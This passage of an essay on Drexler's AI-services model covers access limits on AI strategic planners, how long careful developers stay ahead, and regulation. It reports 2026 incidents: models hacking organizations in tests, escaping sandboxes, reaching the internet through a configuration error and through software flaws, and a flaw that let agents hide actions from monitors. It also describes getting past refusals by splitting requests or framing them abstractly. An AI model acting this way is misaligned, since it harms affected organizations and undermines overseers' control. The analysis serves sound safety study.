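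Anthropic's experience may not apply to hospitals or armies. A software team can often undo a bad decision within hours, while a commander can't undo an attack. The higher stakes might make her more careful with AI advice or more afraid to ignore it.

### Who may use a planner

The prospect that leaders will keep strategic decisions for themselves is reassuring only if they make those decisions well. When a questioner asked in 2018 whether the technology giants could get alignment right, Drexler replied that he worried more about "whether the organizations themselves are aligned with general goals". He expected people to exploit strategic AI before an AI system did so for itself, partly because people understand how to get away with things while intelligence agencies are watching.

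People could misuse many of a cancer planner's abilities. To design a ten-year programme, it would have to predict how regulators, rival companies, patients and politicians would respond. A drug company could use the same abilities to plan a ten-year campaign to weaken the regulator, and a general could use them to plan a coup.

Access rules would have to specify who may use the planner, what they may ask, and who makes the rules. A cancer charity can easily identify users by having staff log in under their own names, but the permitted questions are harder to define. Someone who asks "How can we get this drug approved sooner?" could want a better trial or a way to pressure officials. The people who interpret the rules would need to know the project well, and they might work for the organization that wants the answer.

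Restricting the planner alone might not achieve much. In Drexler's model, complex services are combinations of simpler ones, and the most useful safety checks may exist only near the top, where a system can compare a complete plan with what people would approve of. The simpler services, which would include forecasting, legal research, simulated negotiations and persuasive writing, would have thousands of ordinary uses, so access to them would be hard to limit. Someone the planner had refused could combine them to produce a similar plan.

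Suppose a harmful plan takes twenty requests, each ordinary enough to have only a 1% chance of alerting the provider. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Even then, the alert would draw attention to only one slightly odd question. If the user spread the requests over several companies, none of them would see the whole plan.

A service that builds new services could presumably build an unrestricted planner, so a rule about planners would also have to cover the systems that can make them.

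### Restriction and entrenched power

Strict limits on access also favour whoever already has it. One objection to Drexler's model is that its stable future would amount to a police state. If a few people with powerful AI could cause enormous harm, the authorities would have to stop people from building AI freely and from using the best services without filters. As technology improved, causing the same harm would take less skill, so the restrictions would have to spread. Enforcing them would mean watching almost everybody. The people in power would keep their own planners and could use them to stay in power.

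Drexler's own position includes parts of this picture. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* summarizes his view that AI services would make it much easier to prevent the development of dangerous agents, through better coordination and surveillance, if governments could muster the political will.

The objection also applies to approaches other than services. Any attempt to stop everyone from building dangerous AI would involve similar controls, and a single superintelligent agent would give even more power to anyone who controlled it. But the objection shows that human control of strategy is a poor goal if it means control by very few people.

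According to The Decoder, in one of Anthropic's scenarios people keep control of the direction of AI development while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic warns that this could bring authoritarian surveillance and manipulation campaigns tailored to individuals. In the past, anyone planning a coup or a huge fraud needed help from many officers or clerks, some of whom might have refused. If each person could do the work of a thousand, the plotters would need far fewer accomplices.

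Access rules could let critics of powerful people use planners, as well as the powerful. A patients' group and the medicines regulator could use the same planner and data as the cancer charity to check whether the charity's list had left out a better programme. An opposition party could do the same with a government's health budget. But this would give more people access to the planner, which the restrictions were supposed to prevent. Wider access seems worth the risk for a cancer budget and much less so for a military campaign, so the rules would probably have to differ by subject.

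### Restricting hacking and restricting planning

AI companies already restrict access to some abilities, mainly those useful for cyberattacks. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, and OpenAI planned to widen access later. Anthropic released one model with two sets of safeguards, under the names Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A developer can therefore restrict an ability for some users without removing it from the model.

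A company could try to offer strategic planning in the same way, but planning differs from hacking in several respects.

| | Cyberattacks | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a harmful request | A request to break into a particular system is often recognizable | A plan to capture a regulator can look like an ordinary business plan |
| Identifying legitimate users | Security staff can show which systems they have permission to test | Almost anyone who runs a company, charity or campaign has good reasons to plan |
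| Testing the ability | Developers can run an attack in a closed environment and see whether it works | It may take years to find out whether a plan worked |
| Cost of refusing | Some programmers and security staff lose useful help | The system becomes worse at nearly every long task |

The last difference matters most. An agent is planning when it divides a two-day programming job into steps, decides which to try first and changes course after a failure. Developers couldn't remove this ability and still have a useful research agent. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary skills, since people use the same knowledge of programs to repair them and to break into them, but its harmful uses are easier to recognize than those of planning.

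Developers could have the system refuse to plan certain things, such as coups or bribery. A determined user could get around this by describing the situation in abstract terms, for example as a game in which one player wants to replace a referee. If the system refused all such abstract questions, it would be useless to economists and many businesses.

It may be more practical to restrict the computing time, private data and means of acting that people need to turn a general ability into strategic power. A provider can measure or withhold each of these. Anyone could ask for a sketch of a cancer programme, but only named staff at the charity could run the planner for several days on confidential hospital records, and nobody could connect it directly to the charity's bank account. These restrictions would become less useful as models learned to produce excellent plans quickly from public information,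 and one company's restrictions would stop being effective once another company offered the same ability without them.

None of these measures restricts the developer. A developer can use a model before any customer does, and at present it largely decides who else may use which version. Outside evaluators could check how it uses its own planners, but only if it lets them see and share the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers speed up. A company could give a similar reason for keeping secret what it asks a strategic planner to do.

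## Will responsible developers stay ahead?

Access rules and task limits restrain only the developers who adopt them. Someone else could still give an agent the whole goal of curing cancer, with a bank account and no deadline. Drexler accepts that a world of AI services could produce such an agent, because those services include building AI systems. He addresses the problem in one sentence of his cancer case study, arguing that if safety need not slow development much, unsafe development "is best viewed as a bad-actor risk".

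Careless AI development would resemble unlicensed surgery if precautions were only a small burden on developers. Nearly all surgeons can manage the requirements for a licence, so the authorities have only a few dangerous ones to find. Similarly, only malicious or reckless developers would skip the precautions, and everyone else could use AI to guard against them. If the precautions were a heavy burden, ordinary companies would start to skip them too.

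The argument therefore depends on the leading developers being careful, on care not slowing them much, and on their lead lasting long enough for the world to build defences. McCluskey (2019), in *Drexler on AI risk*, thought it plausible that fairly responsible organizations would develop AI services well before anyone else had AI as powerful, but called this one of the weakest parts of the analysis. He was about 50% confident that AI services and a normal degree of vigilance would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

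### Building defences first

Bostrom warned that a superintelligent agent might gain "superpowers" in hacking, strategy or manipulation. Drexler points out that, by Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. An agent that hacks better than any person does not have a hacking superpower if the systems defending banks are as capable as it is.

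Drexler wants the world to prepare before dangerous agents appear, while nobody is resisting. The work would have four parts:

1. AI systems design attacks and defences against one another in simulations. The designers make the simulated attacks unrealistically effective and give the defenders far more resources, so that a defence that holds has plenty to spare.
2. The world puts the best defences in place before anyone needs them.
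3. Surveillance sets an upper limit on what each untrusted party could physically do.
4. Security services block threats, preferably with mild measures.

In such a world, a company might still tell an agent to cure cancer by any means. If the agent tried to clear a forest for laboratories, the security services would notice the machinery arriving and stop it. They could do this even if the agent had terrible values, so the defences don't require solving the alignment problem.

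Drexler calls this an abstract sketch, "not a map of a road or a destination". He does not explain how governments that are powerful and suspicious would come to agree on it.

The time available depends on how far ahead the careful developers are. Suppose that without any precautions they could start building these defences L months before a reckless developer could build a dangerous agent. If care delays them by d months, the world has

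L − d

months to finish the defences. With a lead of twelve months and a delay of two, it has ten. If the delay is as long as the lead, it has none.

### Are the leaders careful?

Drexler expected safety researchers to advise responsible developers, who would have learned from small failures before they faced large ones, much as small aircraft crashed before large ones did. He predicted that developers would study, avoid or tolerate odd failures in their systems, but would not ignore them.

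The small failures have already happened. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in 2026, and the companies have acknowledged all of them. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organizations. Google's model broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

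Anthropic has also weakened a safety commitment. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing more dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This links two of Drexler's assumptions, because if the leaders are careful only while they are well ahead, a shrinking lead would make them less careful as well as leave them less time.

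Even so, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down later that year. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September the company paused again because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

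Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, eleven days after its stock market debut. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. It is using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computers that better protect its models from theft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular security problem had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is not satisfactory.

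In these cases, developers accepted delay for the sake of safety, as Drexler's argument requires. But OpenAI paused only after its models had escaped, and both companies decided for themselves how long to wait.

Outside advisers have been useful, as Drexler hoped. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

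### What care costs

Drexler had a good reason to expect that care would take little extra effort. Developers already want their systems to behave predictably, test them before release, and build them from parts that engineers can understand and replace. He suggested that early safety guidelines could mostly consist of existing good practice, which would place little burden on anyone. He also considered the AI research of 2019 safe from extreme risks, partly because the systems could do so little. That reassurance no longer holds, since models have broken into other companies' systems during tests. Stopping a training run or cutting off its internet access also goes beyond ordinary good practice.

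McCluskey compares the choice with one from nanotechnology, where Drexler first described machines that copy themselves and later recommended factories in which no single machine could copy itself. The factories were safer and had few drawbacks, so most developers would clearly prefer them. McCluskey argues that the incentives are less clear in AI because it is harder to tell whether general agents would have advantages.

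The pauses of 2026 give some idea of how much of their lead developers could lose by delaying. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about four months. The table compares each delay with that lead, counted as 120 days.

| Developer and month | What it delayed | Length | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training of its latest models for release | 14 days | 12% |
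| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | 9% |
| Anthropic, November | Early training of its next model | 42 days | 35% |

A company could absorb one such delay and stay ahead, but three six-week delays would use up its whole four-month lead if competitors kept working. The percentages are only a rough guide. A company can do other research while a training run waits, so it may lose less than the full delay, but security work can keep its engineers busy after training resumes.

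OpenAI accomplished a good deal during its short September pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions before it resumed training on 1 October. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

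Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future models. This should delay progress by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, then in 14 days with the old one they do what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, and lose about 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose seven days. The delay grows as AI does more of the research, which is also when the precaution matters most.

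Developers could lose far more time if their best system turns out to be powerful but untrustworthy. As an example of a way out, Drexler suggests going back to a saved version from before the trouble and developing it again, this time rewarding systems for being compact. The result would be a small program that is good at learning but contains almost no knowledge of the world, and so has nothing to build a dangerous plan from. Developers could then train it for particular jobs. This might well work, but repeating months of development could use up a four-month lead by itself.

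Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. That is mildly encouraging about the commercial cost of caution, though a share price doesn't measure how far a company falls behind in research.

McCluskey guessed that having people check the subtasks would delay a cure for cancer by somewhere between hours and months, compared with leaving the work to an agent, and that most people would accept this to reduce the risk. Patients may disagree. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, a six-week delay in reaching patients would mean about 1,150 more deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he started as a biologist hoping to find better treatments for major diseases, and went into AI because he thought it could speed up that work. So even when no competitor is catching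 up, delay is justified only if it prevents something worse than the lost time.

### How long the lead lasts

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the most capable models on cyber tasks. A developer can limit who uses its best hacking model, but within about half a year anyone may be able to download one that is nearly as good and remove its safeguards.

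The practical lead may be larger than the four-month lag suggests. A model that matches another on tests can still be worse at long, unfamiliar work, and few people can afford the computers to run thousands of agents. But a careful developer's nearest rival is probably another large company, which may be much less than four months behind.

McCluskey also worried about smaller groups. If he had known that human-level AI required expensive hardware, he would have been more confident that large, cautious institutions would reach it first. But Drexler had argued that existing supercomputers might match the brain's basic capacity, which would let more kinds of organization compete. A poorly funded start-up might be more tempted than a large company to risk building a general agent.

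Drexler notes that the leaders could also move far ahead of everyone else if AI speeds up AI research and they keep their best tools to themselves. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a rival four months behind can do tasks half as long as the leader can. If the doubling time falls to one month, a rival still four months behind can do tasks only a sixteenth as long.

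But even a wide gap helps only if people build the defences in time. During the September pause, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The flaw could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, about seven months earlier, but they didn't know it was a security problem and didn't release a new version at the time.

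The example supports Drexler's hope that AI can find weaknesses quickly, because the agents found this one during an 11-day pause. It also shows how slowly a repair can reach the people who need it. The delay would probably have been shorter if anyone had known of the danger. But Drexler's defences include physical surveillance and security forces, which are much harder to update than a compression tool.

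A long lead is also dangerous, because a government with a large enough secret lead might decide that trying to take over the world was an acceptable risk. If the United States secretly developed far better hardware for running AI and classified all the research that followed, a rival that stole the software would still lack the machines to run it well. In a talk on his proposal, Drexler argued that fear of being stopped would deter anyone from trying to take over the world. An attempt would mean overthrowing the government of China, for example, and China would respond to any credible threat. This deterrent depends on China's AI being good enough to recognize the threat and respond. Even equally matched powers might attack if their AI systems predicted that whoever moved first would win.

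The lead that gives a careful developer time to build defences could therefore also give its government the kind of superpower those defences are meant to prevent. Drexler partly answers this by suggesting that complementary abilities be divided among several organizations, so that they depend on one another and can see what the others are doing. For instance, one might make the chips, another train the models and a third run the security services. This would make a secret takeover harder, but the organizations would have to agree to the arrangement before any of them was far enough ahead to refuse.

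### If the lead is too short

A careful developer could slow down without losing its lead if its reckless rival slowed down too. If both delay by d months, the lead is still L, and everyone has d more months to prepare before the dangerous agent arrives. If only the careful developer delays, its lead shrinks.

Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but he opposes a full stop. KTVU quotes him calling a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The same could happen if the industry slowed down and those states did not. A voluntary agreement also does not constrain developers who refuse to sign it, and Drexler's defences are meant to protect against those developers.

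Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic and five other companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Illinois has passed a law that relies on audits, which can show whether a developer follows its rules but are only as strict as those rules.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers and demand that they restrict or withdraw a model. However, the Act mainly covers models that developers put on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

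Amodei's November proposals would close that gap. According to Scripps News, he called for risk assessments that include models used only inside AI companies, mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organizations, and measures to prevent recursive self-improvement. The proposals go further than the accord he had signed, but Congress would have to turn them into law.

None of these measures sets a general limit on how broad an AI system's goal may be. A company could test its agent, pass an audit, secure the model against theft, and then tell the agent to cure cancer. The proposed measures against recursive self-improvement come closest, because they would restrict one very broad use of AI, building its own successors.

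A law could limit breadth more directly by requiring a written purpose, budget, deadline and list of permitted actions for any agent that can spend money or operate equipment. Auditors could compare these limits with bank records and computer logs, which would be easier than judging whether the agent had good motives. Each project as a whole would also need limits, as in the cancer programme (Section 6).

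McCluskey suggested a warning sign that would make such a law more urgent. If developers found they had to give their systems broad goals to compete, he wrote, this would show that the risks were high and that something was wrong with the services approach. Regulators could see this happening only if developers had to tell them what goals they give their agents.
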